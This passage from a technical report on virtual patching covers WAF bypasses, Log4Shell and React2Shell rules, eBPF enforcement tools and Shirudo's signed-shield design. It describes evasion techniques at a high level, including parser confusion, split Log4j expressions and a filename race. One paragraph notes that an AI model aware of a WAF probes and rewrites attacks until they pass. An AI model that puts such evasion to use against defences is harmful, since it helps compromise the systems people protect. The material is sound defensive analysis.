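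Akhavani and colleagues tested how often this happens. They placed small applications built with popular web frameworks behind five WAFs: AWS WAF, Microsoft Azure WAF, Google Cloud Armor, Cloudflare and the open-source ModSecurity. They started with simple attacks that all five WAFs blocked, then used a fuzzer, a program that generates many variations of an input, to change everything in the request except the attack. A bypass counted only if the request passed the WAF and the application recovered the attack intact. This excluded the many malformed requests that WAFs let through but no application can read.

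Out of 373,670 requests, the researchers found 1,207 unique bypasses: 557 in requests with JSON bodies, 351 in multipart form data and 299 in XML. JSON and XML are text formats for structured data, and browsers use multipart to upload files. In one example, a request specifies the boundary between its parts in an unusual way. The WAF uses one boundary and reads only harmless text, while the application uses another and reads the attack.

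The total of 1,207 bypasses overstates their variety because it counts each combination of WAF and framework separately. The bypasses fall into 24 classes. But every framework tested was open to at least one bypass, and so were four of the five WAFs. None worked against AWS WAF, which suggests that careful parsing can prevent most of the problem.

The researchers also checked whether the bypasses would matter on real websites, and reported that more than 90% of sites accepted multipart data in place of the ordinary form format. An attacker could therefore switch to the format with the weaker parsing. The figure comes from the password-reset pages of a few dozen sites, so it's only a rough guide.

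The vendors all acknowledged the findings. Google paid a bounty, Cloudflare said it was working on a fix, and Microsoft was already replacing the affected ruleset. The researchers also built a program that sits in front of the WAF, rewrites multipart requests in a standard form and rejects those that break the standard. It rejected 55 of 63 sample bypasses and rewrote the other eight, which Cloudflare's WAF then blocked. The program might also reject some legitimate requests from old or unusual client software.

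The wider problem remained open in late 2025. *HTTP Request Synchronization Defeats Discrepancy Attacks* (2025) found no earlier comprehensive solution in research or commercial products, and proposed its own defense.

### Log4Shell and the rewriting of rules

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a library that Java programs use to keep logs. Log4j replaced certain expressions in logged text with other data, and one type of expression could make it load and run code from a server that the attacker controlled. Many applications log details of every request, such as the name of the visitor's browser, so an attacker only had to put the expression in one of those details.

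The flaw became public in a tweet at 14:25 UTC on December 9, 2021. Graham-Cumming and Martinho, in *Exploitation of Log4j CVE-2021-44228 before public disclosure*, report that Cloudflare recorded the first attempt to exploit it nine minutes later. The company later found three earlier attempts, from December 1, in its data. No WAF had a rule for the flaw then because defenders didn't know about it.

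*CVE-2021-44228*, by Gabor and Bluehs, lists Cloudflare's first three rules, which inspected the headers, the body and the address. Attackers first sent the expression in plain form, which simple rules caught, and then began to disguise it. A capable WAF can undo ordinary encoding before it applies a rule, but Log4j's expressions could also contain other expressions. An attacker could split the word a rule looked for into pieces that Log4j would join later, so the word never appeared in the request. This is another form of the parsing problem, because the WAF checks the text as it arrives, while Log4j acts on the evaluated text.

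Graham-Cumming and Martinho concluded that WAF vendors should treat the two characters that open any such expression as suspicious. A rule this broad is harder to evade, but it can also block a programmer from posting harmless code on a forum. Cloudflare blocked an average of 5,483 requests a minute on December 10 and 27,439 a minute on December 12.

Within a week, researchers found a second flaw, and people who had already installed the first official fix, Log4j 2.15.0, had to update again to 2.16.0. According to Cloudflare's *Protection against CVE-2021-45046, the additional Log4j RCE vulnerability* (2021), the existing firewall rules protected equally well against both flaws.

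### React2Shell and the Cloudflare outage

The React2Shell vulnerability shows how well virtual patching can work when defenders get advance notice. React is a popular library for building websites, and its Server Components feature runs part of a site's code on the server. In December 2025, React's developers disclosed that the server rebuilt program objects from data in a request without checking that data properly. An attacker could run code on the server with one request, without an account.

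CyberScoop's *Inside Vercel’s sleep-deprived race to contain React2Shell* reports that Vercel, which maintains the React-based framework Next.js, privately coordinated a response with the large cloud providers before the disclosure. The React team published the flaw and its patch on December 3, four days after a developer reported it.

Cloudflare (2025) deployed its rule at 17:00 GMT on December 2 and set it to block by default, even for customers on free plans. Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2025) shows that the rule first had a generic name, probably to avoid revealing the flaw. The next day, Cloudflare renamed it after React without changing its logic. Fastly's *CVE-2025-55182 virtual patch enabled by default* (2025) also dates its rule to December 2, but Fastly didn't turn it on for all customers of its newer WAF until later. AWS (2025) also updated its default rules but told customers to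 install the patch anyway.

Attackers began probing within hours of the disclosure. A real public exploit appeared about 30 hours after the disclosure, according to *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025), a website by the flaw's discoverer. By then, sites behind Cloudflare had had a rule in place for about two days.

Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports that the company's rules matched 582 million requests from December 3 to 11. Many came from scanners, including some that security companies run to find vulnerable sites, so the total is not a count of attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

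The first rules also had gaps. Vercel offered $50,000 for each new way around its WAF. More than 116 researchers took part, and Vercel paid $1 million for 20 techniques. Cloudflare added a second rule against bypasses and released an improved version of it on December 10.

The outage came from another attempt to close a gap. To inspect a request's body, Cloudflare's WAF first holds it in memory, and the limit was 128 KB. Next.js accepts bodies of up to 1 MB by default, so an attack placed far enough into a large request could have escaped inspection. On December 5, Cloudflare was raising the limit to 1 MB. In its report on the outage, Cloudflare (2025) explains what happened next:

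1. Engineers rolled out the larger limit gradually and noticed that an internal tool for testing WAF rules didn't support it.
2. Customers' traffic didn't depend on this tool, so the engineers turned it off. They used a configuration system that sends changes to the whole network within seconds, with no gradual rollout.
3. The test rules ran through a rule whose action was to execute another set of rules. Engineers had never used the emergency off switch on a rule of this type.
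4. Cloudflare's older proxy, the program that passes requests on to customers' sites, skipped the rule correctly but then tried to read its results. There were none, and the proxy returned an error instead of the website.

The failures lasted from 08:47 to 09:12 UTC, ending after engineers reversed the change. They affected customers who account for about 28% of the HTTP traffic that Cloudflare serves. The outage happened because turning off the testing tool everywhere at once triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. Neither the React2Shell rule nor the larger limit caused it.

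A site went down if it used the older proxy and Cloudflare's main ruleset, whether or not it used React. The protection therefore took down many sites that didn't have the flaw. A faulty live patch can also crash a machine, but Canonical's staged releases limit how many machines receive it before someone notices.

Cloudflare had suffered a longer outage on November 18, also caused by a configuration change that spread instantly. In *Code Orange*, the company promised to roll out such changes in stages and conceded that near-instant deployment is "rarely necessary." It has since completed the work that it says would have prevented both outages. The React2Shell rule was live the day before the disclosure, so an extra hour of staged rollout would have added little risk. Speed mattered more with Log4Shell, because attacks started after nine minutes and every hour of delay left sites exposed.

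### AI-written rules and AI-written attacks

Some rule writing is now automated. *RuleForge* (Garg, Hager and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS) that uses language models to write rules for detecting attacks on known web flaws. The US National Vulnerability Database published more than 48,000 flaws in 2025, including more than 15 high-severity flaws for every rule that an AWS team could write by hand.

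RuleForge generates firewall rules from public templates that describe how to test for a flaw. A model writes five candidate rules and can revise each up to five times. A candidate must classify at least eight of ten invented requests correctly, and a model then estimates how likely the rule is to miss attacks or flag harmless requests. Rules that don't inspect the request body also run against real traffic, where more than 70% of the IP addresses whose requests they match must have a record of malicious activity. A security engineer reviews the rules that pass these checks.

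In a test on 50 flaws, adding the model's criticism cut the number of rules with false positives by 67% without reducing the number of good rules. Human review is still necessary because a rule can miss two of the seven attacks and still pass the test with invented requests. RuleForge also depends mainly on published templates, so it speeds up protection after a flaw is public but does little before then.

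Attackers can also automate their work. In *Defend against frontier cyber models*, Cloudflare reports that a model with information that a WAF is in place will test what it blocks and rewrite the attack until it gets through. Thousands of superficial variations are less of a threat, because one good rule catches most of them. Cloudflare recommends also scoring every request with machine learning and using allowlists for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data.

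Cloudflare, which sells both products, overstates the benefit of an allowlist when it says one "neutralizes" the attacker's advantage. An allowlist makes most variations of an attack useless when a field accepts only a number, but it can't be that strict with a comment field. A parsing difference can also get an attack past an allowlist as easily as past a denylist.

### Attacks that don't pass through the WAF

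A WAF inspects only the web traffic that passes through it. An attacker who finds a server's own network address can bypass the WAF if the server accepts direct connections. Malicious data can also arrive by other routes. Graham-Cumming and Martinho warned that logged text doesn't always come from the internet, so companies had to update Log4j even on internal systems. Filtering inside the application, as Shirudo did in its Java4Shell demonstration, can cover these routes too.

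A WAF inspects web requests, so it can't detect a local attack on the kernel, which is made through system calls, and no WAF rule could block the kernel exploits that OpenAI's agents built. A rule might stop an attack on a web application that would let an intruder onto the machine, but it can't stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password or a malicious program that an employee installs. To block the system call itself, a defender needs something that runs on the machine, such as an eBPF program attached to one of the kernel's security hooks.

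## eBPF security tools before Shirudo

Many companies ran eBPF security programs on their servers years before Shirudo, mostly to detect break-ins. The tools that manage these programs attach them to hooks in the kernel and compare the events there with an operator's rules. For example, an operator might want to know when a web server starts a command shell, because intruders usually need one and web servers rarely do.

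Falco, one of the best-known tools, reports suspicious actions but does not stop them. One of its default rules covers password files, SSH keys and other secrets, and lists the programs that have a good reason to read them. If any other program reads one of these files, Falco raises an alert. By then the program already has the contents, and someone has to respond. Tetragon and KubeArmor can stop an action as well as report it.

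Whether a tool can block an action depends mostly on where its program attaches. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) rewrites that Falco rule for a research system called BPFence. The new version covers the same files but attaches to a security hook, so it blocks reads of those files instead of reporting them.

### What a program can do at each hook

Monitoring programs usually attach to tracepoints, which are places kernel developers have marked for observation, or to kprobes, which an administrator can put on almost any kernel instruction. At either, an eBPF program can read and record data. It can also end the current process by sending it SIGKILL, a signal the process can't ignore.

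At some functions, the program can make the kernel skip the function and return a value that the program chooses. Linux has this feature for error injection, in which developers make a function fail on purpose to test whether the rest of the kernel handles the failure correctly. It works only on functions that developers have marked as safe for it. A program type called fmod_ret (short for "modify return") can do the same, and it also works on the kernel's security checks. According to Tetragon's *Enforcement* page, system calls and security check functions are generally the only ones that can be overridden this way.

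BPF LSM programs attach directly to the security hooks. If such a program returns an error, the kernel refuses the operation.

| Where the program attaches | Can it kill the process? | Can it refuse the operation? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracepoint | Yes | No |
| kprobe | Yes | Only at functions marked for error injection |
| fmod_ret | Yes | Yes, but it attaches only to marked functions and security checks |
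| BPF LSM hook | Yes | Yes |

Galletta counts all kprobes as observation only. This is too strict, because Tetragon blocks system calls from kprobes.

The choice of hook also affects whether an eBPF program checks the same data that the kernel uses. In *Security superpowers with eBPF and Tetragon* (2025), Liz Rice of Isovalent, the company that developed Tetragon, describes a way to trick programs that run at the start of a system call. When a process asks to open a file, the eBPF program reads the file's name from the process's memory, and the kernel copies the name a moment later. Another thread of the same process can change the name in between, so the eBPF program checks the name of a harmless file and the kernel opens a secret one. The trick fails at a security hook, which runs after the kernel has copied the name and found the file.

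### Killing a process and refusing an operation

Older tools send each event to a program in user space, which compares it with the rules and, if necessary, has the kernel kill the process. By then, the forbidden action is complete. Tetragon compares the event with the rules inside the kernel and sends the kill signal immediately, so, according to Rice's slides, the forbidden action never completes.

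When Tetragon sends a kill signal to a process that is reading a file, the process never returns from its system call, so it can't use what it read, according to Tetragon's *Policy Enforcement* page. If the process is writing to a file, the documentation warns that the data may end up in the file anyway. The developers therefore advise combining the signal with an override of the return value when the operation must not happen.

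The difference matters even more for kernel flaws. An attacker might pass 200 bytes to `set_label`, the invented driver function with the unchecked 64-byte buffer. A program on a kprobe could notice the call and send SIGKILL, but the signal takes effect only when the process is about to return to user space. If the device is ready, `set_label` copies all 200 bytes before then. The attacker's process dies, but the copy has already corrupted the kernel memory next to the buffer, which other processes depend on.

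Refusing an operation also does less harm than killing the process when a rule is wrong. The process gets an ordinary error, such as EPERM ("operation not permitted"), and can usually carry on. In a database, a mistaken refusal might make one query fail instead of stopping the whole database, as SIGKILL would. Haesbaert, writing for the security company Elastic, calls refusal at a security hook the preferred method and treats killing as a fallback for older kernels and for processors on which BPF LSM doesn't work.

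### Why eBPF can't replace a kernel function

The live patch for `set_label` adds a length check. If developers had marked `set_label` for error injection, an eBPF program could protect it equally well by returning an error for any call with more than 64 bytes. But developers mark few functions this way, and they are unlikely to have marked one in an obscure driver.

Even at a marked function, the program can only let the function run or skip it. It can't add a missing lock in the middle, correct a local variable or run different code in the function's place. The limit exists because the verifier can't show that the kernel will still work after someone changes part of one of its functions.

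The defender can usually still block the system call that leads to the flaw, but the security hook for that call might not receive the label's length. The eBPF program would then have to refuse every label, even harmless ones. Blocking a feature entirely works well when hardly anyone needs it. Cloudflare used a BPF LSM program this way in 2026 against a kernel flaw called Copy Fail.

### Tetragon and its policies

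Isovalent released Tetragon as open source in 2022, and Cisco later bought the company. Operators write a policy, a text file that names the kernel function to attach to, the calls to look for and the action to take. Tetragon then loads the eBPF programs, so operators don't write eBPF code themselves.

This is the main part of a policy, adapted from an example in Rice's talk:

```yaml
spec:
  kprobes:
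  - call: "security_file_permission"
    syscall: false
    args:
    - index: 0
      type: "file"
    selectors:
    - matchArgs:
      - index: 0
        operator: "Equal"
        values: ["/srv/payroll.db"]
      matchBinaries:
      - operator: "NotIn"
        values: ["/usr/bin/payroll"]
      matchActions:
      - action: Override
        argError: -1
```

The kernel calls `security_file_permission` before a program reads or writes an open file. Under the policy, if any program other than the payroll software tries to read or write the payroll database, Tetragon skips this check and returns -1 (EPERM), so the kernel refuses the access.

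This policy would also stop the nightly backup, because the backup program isn't on the list. An operator can avoid such surprises by first using the action `Post`, which only reports matching calls, much like log-only mode on a WAF.

In Rice's demonstration, turning on one Tetragon policy raised the number of eBPF programs on the machine from 18 to 25 and the number of maps from 29 to 72. A map is a table in kernel memory that eBPF programs can share. One of these maps had a single entry, the file path from the policy. Tetragon's programs are general-purpose and read what to look for from the maps.

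Rice puts the overhead of tracking program starts at under 2%. Galletta cites an independent study that measured overhead of 9.79% for Tetragon and 9.96% for Falco. That study used a micro-benchmark, which repeats one operation and usually overstates the overhead on a normal server.

According to Tetragon's *Selectors* page, a policy can have up to five selectors, each with filters for properties such as arguments, program paths and privileges. The filters apply only to the current event. Suppose an intruder uses a hacked server to read an SSH key, connect to another machine on port 22 (the usual SSH port) and then run a command. Each step is normal by itself, so blocking any one of them would break legitimate work. The sign of an intrusion is that the same process does all three, and Galletta found that a single Tetragon policy can't express this.

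Galletta built BPFence to fill this gap. It turns a policy into one eBPF program per hook, and the programs share a map that records what each process has done. In the SSH example, the first program records that the process read the key, the second records the connection, and the third kills the process when it tries to run a command. Other programs pass a process's history on to any processes it starts, so an attacker can't evade the policy just by splitting the steps between a parent and a child.

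Galletta tested BPFence on seven attack patterns, with one malicious and one harmless program for each. BPFence made no mistakes, but a test this small is little evidence of how often it would raise false alarms on a busy server. For example, a deployment script with built-in SSH support might do the same three things for legitimate reasons, and BPFence would kill it. With two policies loaded, the web server nginx handled 5.5% fewer requests per second.

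BPFence can also serve as a stopgap. Galletta wrote policies against public exploits for six kernel flaws. One policy covers both Copy Fail and Fragnesia, which are in different parts of the kernel. Exploits for both set up an unusual type of cryptographic socket and then run a program with root's permissions, and the policy forbids this combination. But Galletta's formal guarantee that BPFence misses no violation doesn't cover attackers who exploit the kernel. Someone who controls the kernel can turn off any eBPF program in it, so a policy has to stop the exploit before it succeeds.

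### Hypershield and Live Protect

Cisco has built two security products on Tetragon. Hypershield, announced in 2024, controls which machines may communicate and, according to Rice's slides, is meant to provide "distributed exploit protection". Live Protect, which is built on Tetragon according to Isovalent's *Cisco and OpenAI introduce Shirudo* (2026), reduces the risk from known flaws in Cisco's own products.

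Rice's slides from June 2025 show how Cisco planned to use Tetragon on network switches. When someone found a flaw in the switch software, the operator's management console would send a small policy for that flaw to a Tetragon agent on each switch. The policy would make the switches safer until the operator could upgrade them. Upgrading a switch is disruptive because it carries traffic for many other machines.

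Cisco was therefore already selling or planning much of what Shirudo does, including small protections that target particular flaws without requiring an upgrade. Rice's slides give no figures for how many flaws these protections had stopped, so the slides are better evidence of Cisco's plans than of results. According to Isovalent, Shirudo is a rewrite of Tetragon that lets AI agents write code instead of policies.

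### PET and checks made from crash reports

*PET* (Wang, Chen and Zeng, 2023) describes a system that goes further than policies, using eBPF to stop known kernel errors before anyone has written a fix. The paper gives 66 days as the average time to fix a kernel flaw.

PET starts from a sanitizer report. A sanitizer is a debugging feature that checks memory accesses as the kernel runs, which makes the kernel too slow for normal use but gives a precise description of any error. Wang and colleagues use CVE-2016-6187 as their example, a flaw in which the kernel writes a zero byte just past the end of a buffer. PET handles it in three steps:

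1. It finds the faulty instruction. The report gives its position in the kernel with the sanitizer, so PET uses debugging information to trace it to a line of source code, and from there to the matching instruction in the ordinary kernel.
2. It works out the condition for the error, which here is that the address to be written lies outside the buffer. It puts this condition into a ready-made eBPF template.
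3. It attaches the resulting program just before the faulty instruction. If the condition is false, the kernel continues as usual. If it is true, the program sends SIGKILL, skips the instruction and jumps to the end of the function, which returns an error.

The function may already have taken a lock or reserved memory when PET stops it early, so other eBPF programs track these resources and release them at the end.

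PET handles use-after-free errors differently. In these errors, the kernel frees an object but later uses its old address, which attackers exploit by filling the freed memory with their own data. PET therefore delays freeing the object and keeps it in quarantine so that its memory can't be reallocated. It regularly scans for remaining references to the object and releases the memory once there are none.

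Wang and colleagues tested PET on 34 flaws. It produced protections in under five minutes, while the real fixes had taken between 17 and 344 days. PET stopped all 31 flaws for which the researchers had a working trigger. They ran every attack 100 times and then used the machine for everyday work for more than three months without a crash. When they changed the attacks to run the faulty code with harmless values, PET did not block them.

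For most flaws, the average slowdown was below 3%. The exception was CVE-2020-14386, which is in a function that handles incoming network packets, so PET's check ran often enough to slow the web servers Apache and nginx by more than 10%. With protections for all 34 flaws loaded at once, most benchmarks ran about 10% slower. The slowdown is acceptable for a few urgent flaws, but it grows with each one added, and OpenAI's pipeline found 948 flaws in one run.

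PET's major practical drawback is that it doesn't run on a standard kernel. eBPF normally can't skip an instruction or jump to the end of a function, so Wang and colleagues added 639 lines of new helpers, which are kernel functions that eBPF programs may call. One of them changes the processor's registers. An operator would have to install this modified kernel and reboot before PET could protect anything, but could add later protections without rebooting.

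The helpers also weaken the case for eBPF's safety. Wang and colleagues assume that PET's programs contain no bugs because the verifier has checked them. But the verifier can't check whether the kernel is still in a consistent state after a program has jumped out of a function and released its locks. PET relies on experts to list the operations that need cleaning up, and the researchers admit that the experts could miss some.

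Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also point out in *VulShield* that a sanitizer report describes one error, but a flaw can cause errors in several places. In CVE-2021-42008, three consecutive lines write past the end of a buffer, and Li and colleagues expect PET to guard only one of them.

VulShield also generates its checks from sanitizer reports but enforces them through a kernel module instead of eBPF. It therefore works on older kernels, needs no changes to the kernel's code and can also protect user-space programs. Its highest measured overhead on a general benchmark was 1.047%. The disadvantage is that, as with a live patch, no verifier checks the module.

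### RapidPatch for embedded devices

Embedded devices, such as the controllers in factory machines, often run a small real-time operating system instead of Linux. *RapidPatch* (2022) says these devices often go unpatched because manufacturers have too many models to prepare a patch for each, and because many devices can't stop working during installation.

RapidPatch puts a small eBPF virtual machine into a device's software. The virtual machine runs the same patch on different processors, so the manufacturer can write a single patch that covers every model with the flaw. *RapidPatch* (He, Zou and colleagues, 2022) reports that the system works on devices with as little as 64 KB of memory and a 64 MHz processor. A patch adds less than 8 microseconds on average, and the overall slowdown is below 0.6%.

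Manufacturers have to prepare for RapidPatch in advance. *AutoPatch* (2024), which presents a competing system, notes that RapidPatch adds an instruction to the start of each function so that a patch can take over there later. It also criticizes RapidPatch's virtual machine for the time and memory it uses, which are scarce on such devices.

RapidPatch uses eBPF but has more in common with kernel live patching than with Tetragon. Li and colleagues classify it as hot patching because it delivers the same correction as the official patch and can't be used until that patch exists. RapidPatch is useful during the packaging and rollout phases, while PET can help during the no-fix phase.

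### Flaws in eBPF itself

A security tool can also give attackers something new to exploit. *eBPF-Based Cybersecurity Mechanisms* (Kostopoulos, Tsakonas and Markakis, 2026) reviewed 54 studies and found that 52 didn't address eBPF's own flaws.

Huang, Sampson and colleagues made the best-known criticism in *SoK: Challenges and Paths Toward Memory Safety for eBPF*, a paper at the 2025 IEEE security symposium. They argue that too much depends on the verifier. Once it accepts a program, the kernel does no further memory-safety checks on it, and the helpers rely on the program to use them correctly. The verifier has also become large and complicated. In Linux 6.11 it had more than 22,000 lines of code, 11 times as many as in its first version.

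Some of the eBPF verifier's flaws come from attempts to make it faster. To save time, the verifier skips a path through a program if the path looks equivalent to one it has already found safe. In CVE-2023-2163, it failed to track that a memory address depended on a second value, so it skipped paths that were not safe. An attacker could then reserve 64 bytes of memory and use an address 128 bytes from the start.

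By the time of the study, Google's syzbot had reported 325 eBPF bugs caused by memory errors. It had found 169 of them since 2023, and 45 were still not fixed. Some of the increase may reflect better testing rather than worse code, but attackers can exploit older bugs too.

Huang and colleagues consider run-time checks on every memory access too slow. But they found that only 37 to 85 memory operations (1.62% to 3.74%) in public eBPF programs could not be fully proved safe. A kernel that checked only those operations would avoid most of the slowdown, so this seems the most practical approach.

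Even a perfect verifier would leave most eBPF flaws in place. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,766 eBPF flaws from 2016 to 2025. Only 520 were in the verifier, while 222 were in the compiler that translates eBPF programs into machine code and 1,851 were in the runtime, which includes the helpers and maps that programs use while they run. Most of the flaws were identified from ordinary kernel bug fixes and only 197 from the public vulnerability database, so the total overstates how many an attacker could use.

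The kernel's developers have mainly responded by limiting who can load eBPF programs. Since late 2021, the kernel has blocked ordinary users from doing so by default. An attacker therefore needs special privileges to exploit the verifier, and someone with full root access can often load a kernel module anyway. Huang and colleagues reply that these protections are optional and that the kernel only partly enforces the privilege limits.

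The restriction works well for a stopgap like Shirudo if the operator leaves it on and controls which programs the machine accepts, for instance by requiring a signature. An attacker then can't supply an eBPF program and can only influence the data that the defender's program processes. The remaining risk is that the defender's program triggers a bug in the eBPF runtime. Many Linux machines already run that risk because systemd, which starts and manages services on most distributions, loads its own eBPF programs.

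## How Shirudo delivers and guards a mitigation

Shirudo delivers each mitigation as an upatch (short for "micropatch"), a signed package of programs, their data and a description. Some upatches only monitor a machine, for example by recording its network connections. An upatch that blocks exploitation of a particular flaw is called a shield.

eBPF upatches run inside the kernel. Java upatches change a Java program in user space. Most of Shirudo's defenses against tampering cover only eBPF upatches.

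Suppose the flaw in `set_label`, the invented driver function, has no fix yet. A program must open the driver's device file to set a label, so an operator decides to let only root open that file. The shield is an eBPF program at the security hook for opening files, and it has to reach 2,000 servers.

### From source code to signed package

The operator or their AI agent writes the program and lists its files in a manifest called a Beefile. The build produces a package with the manifest, the upatch and any extra files. Fastabend and colleagues often add a reproducer, a test program that triggers the flaw, so that testers can check whether the shield works. An operator should probably leave the reproducer out of packages for production servers, where it could help an intruder exploit the flaw.

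In the designers' workflow, marking a new version in the source code repository starts the build and publishes the package to an OCI registry, a type of server many companies already use to distribute container images.

The operator signs the upatch with a private key before publishing it. A signature normally covers a file's exact bytes, but this doesn't work for most eBPF programs because their bytes change from machine to machine. For example, the shield has to read a user ID from a kernel record. If the ID starts at byte 8 of that record in one kernel and at byte 16 in another, the finished program has to differ too.

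The Linux kernel documentation's *BPF signing* page describes the solution. The operator signs a small eBPF program called a loader, together with the data it will use, which includes the unfinished shield:

```text
Sig(I_loader || D_meta)
```

Here `I_loader` is the loader's instructions, `D_meta` is the data, and `||` joins the two end to end. These bytes are the same on every machine. The kernel checks the signature and then runs the loader, which fills in the right positions for that kernel and loads the finished shield.

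An attacker with root might try to swap the data after the signature check. To prevent this, the data is kept in a map that only this loader can use, and the kernel blocks user-space programs from changing the map, then checks the signature. In an earlier version, the loader compared the data with a stored hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data does. According to the Linux-security-module mailing list's *Verify BPF signed loader at load time* (2026), security developers kept objecting that the kernel never checked the data. Since July 2026, the kernel's eBPF developers have had code that makes the kernel do this check.

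A valid signature shows who produced the upatch and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the upatch is safe or that it works. The verifier must also accept both the loader and the shield, but a badly written rule can pass both the signature check and the verifier.

### How a server knows what to load

Shirudo's tree manifest is a list of operations that the operator can add to but not edit. Each operation adds or deletes an upatch and has a higher sequence number than the last. It includes a selector for the machines it applies to, along with the package's location and hash, so a machine can check that it downloaded the right file.

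With invented names and most details left out, the list might look like this:

```text
41  add     label-shield 1.0   test servers
42  add     label-shield 1.0   all other servers
43  add     label-shield 1.1   all servers
44  delete  label-shield 1.0   all servers
```

An ordinary server that has processed every entry up to 40 skips entry 41, loads version 1.0, loads version 1.1 and then removes 1.0. Because it loads the new version before removing the old one, the server is never without a shield. A server that was switched off for a week goes through the same entries when it comes back on and ends up in the same state. To undo the update, the operator adds an entry that loads version 1.0 again and another that deletes 1.1.

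The operator can wait an hour between entries 41 and 42 to see whether anything breaks on the test servers. Cloudflare's React2Shell outage shows why waiting is worthwhile even when a rule is urgent. Shirudo's selectors allow a staged rollout, but an operator in a hurry can still send a bad shield to every server at once.

A selector can also name a build ID, an identifier that differs for every compiled version of the kernel. Fastabend and colleagues call build IDs critical for upatches that attach to a specific instruction inside a function. For example, a more precise shield for `set_label` might attach 48 bytes into the function, just before the copy. In another build, the instruction there might do something else, and the shield would check the wrong data.

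A shield close to the flaw needs a separate version for each kernel build, which is also one of the main drawbacks of live patching. For a shield at a security hook, one package can serve many kernels because the loader adjusts the shield to each kernel's records. However, a shield at a hook usually blocks more than one close to the flaw.

Sequence numbers also make it harder to pass off an old list as current. A server that has processed entry 44 can detect that a list ending at 42 is out of date. But an attacker who controls the registry could stop sending new entries, so the operator has to track the latest number each server has reached.

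### No daemon and no open port

Tetragon relies on a daemon, a program that runs continuously in the background. An intruder with root can try to stop a daemon, and a daemon that accepts commands over the network also has an open port that attackers can target.

Shirudo's program checks the tree manifest, loads or removes upatches, and then exits, so there is no daemon. The eBPF programs stay in the kernel because an entry called a link keeps each one attached to its hook. The server opens all connections itself, so it needs no open port.

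The disadvantage is that the operator can't push a shield to the servers. If the servers check for updates every ten minutes, a new shield can take ten minutes to arrive, far longer than a new WAF rule takes at Cloudflare. The delay hardly matters if the shield took hours to write. Bisi's *Shirudo* (2026), an early look by an engineer who had tried only Isovalent's introductory lab, says the pull system "requires operational design", meaning each company has to work out its own update schedule.

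The servers can also send data to a central collector. In one example from the designers, a network shield reports how many connections it has allowed and how many it has denied. A sudden jump in denials could be caused by an attack or by a shield that is breaking normal traffic, and the operator has to find out which.

### Loading and removing a shield

When one of the 2,000 servers reaches the entry for its shield, it does the following:

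1. It downloads the package and compares it with the hash in the tree manifest.
2. It passes the loader and its data to the kernel, which checks the signature.
3. Another eBPF program, which Shirudo installed at boot, decides whether to accept the key that made the signature.
4. The verifier checks the loader. The loader then runs and submits the finished shield, which the verifier also checks.
5. Shirudo attaches the shield to its hook and records the load in the TPM, the machine's security chip.

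The signature does not yet cover attaching or removing the program. The loader passes the finished program back to user space, and Shirudo's own software attaches it. The designers want the signed loader to attach the program inside the kernel, and they want the same protection for removal.

To remove a shield, the operator adds a delete entry. This isn't necessary if the selector names the flawed kernel's build ID and the machine reboots into a permanently fixed kernel. The reboot clears the shield from memory, and Shirudo doesn't load it again because the new kernel has a different build ID. If the machine crashes and restarts into the old kernel, Shirudo reapplies the shield during startup.

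### An intruder who already has root

A shield against a kernel flaw is meant to stop an ordinary user from becoming root, but an intruder might get root another way, such as with an administrator's stolen password. On an ordinary Linux machine, root can remove any eBPF program and load others, including ones that spy on users. Shirudo tries to prevent both with a sealed set of keys, a check on every eBPF program and labels on its own files.

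A keyring is a collection of keys that the kernel uses to check signatures. Before Shirudo, Linux could check an eBPF program's signature against its system keyrings or a keyring chosen by whoever loaded the program. Replacing a key in the system keyrings can require rebuilding the kernel. The check proves little when the person loading the program chooses the keyring, because an intruder could put any key in it.

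Borkmann, one of Shirudo's designers, wrote a patch that adds a keyring just for eBPF. By default, the kernel seals the keyring while it is empty. If the operator sets a boot option, the keyring stays open during early startup so the machine can add the operator's public key. Startup software then seals it. The kernel ignores the keyring until it contains a key and is sealed.

According to a companion patch by Borkmann, when this option is set the kernel also refuses keyrings supplied by whoever loads a program. Root can't change this until the next reboot. The system keyrings are still available, so the operator must decide whether to trust programs signed with those keys.

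The keyring alone doesn't keep unsigned programs out. Linux only records whether an eBPF program has a valid signature, and by default it loads unsigned ones as before. Shirudo therefore installs a BPF LSM program early in the boot process, at a hook that the kernel calls whenever someone tries to load an eBPF program. The rule, adapted from an example in the Linux kernel documentation, is roughly this:

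```text
if   the program has no valid signature
or   the signature comes from an untrusted keyring
then refuse to load it
```

This can break other software. According to a talk on eBPF signing at the Linux Plumbers Conference, requiring a signature on every program breaks tools that generate eBPF programs as they run, such as bpftrace, which engineers use to diagnose problems, and Cilium, Isovalent's networking software. A company that uses Falco or Tetragon would also need signed versions of those tools' eBPF programs, and may have to choose between Shirudo's protection and tools it already depends on.

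Labels protect upatches after they are loaded. Shirudo attaches a label named `security.bpf.shirudo` to its own program, its files and the links that keep its eBPF programs in place. The BPF LSM program lets only labeled programs access labeled files and stops all other programs from adding or changing the label. For example, the kernel blocks an intruder with root from deleting the link that keeps the `set_label` shield in place.

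The label belongs to the file, so reaching the file under another name doesn't help the intruder. A new file could be vulnerable briefly between its creation and its labeling, so another addition to Linux applies the label before any other program can see the file.

These defenses cover eBPF, but root has other ways to change a kernel. Garrett (2026) points out in *Linux Lockdown and Hibernation (again)* that root could traditionally load a kernel module to make any change, or have a hardware device overwrite the kernel's memory. An operator therefore also has to restrict modules and direct memory access. Secure boot also matters because it stops an intruder from restarting the machine into a modified kernel that lacks the protections.

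Like BPFence, Shirudo can't protect itself from someone who has already exploited the kernel. An attacker could switch it off by exploiting a second kernel flaw that isn't shielded.

### What the TPM record proves

The TPM has registers that software can't set directly. It can only extend them, which means combining the old value with a new event:

```text
new value = H(old value || H(event))
```

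`H` is a hash function. The register's final value depends on all the events and their order, and nobody can feasibly find an event that would return the register to an earlier value. Shirudo extends a register when it starts and whenever it loads or removes an upatch, processes a tree operation or changes a key. It also writes each event to a log.

If an intruder gets Shirudo to remove the `set_label` shield and then deletes the log entry for the removal, anyone who recalculates the value from the shortened log will get a different result from the one in the TPM. Shirudo makes this comparison itself before each operation. If the values don't match, it loads nothing and treats the machine as tainted.

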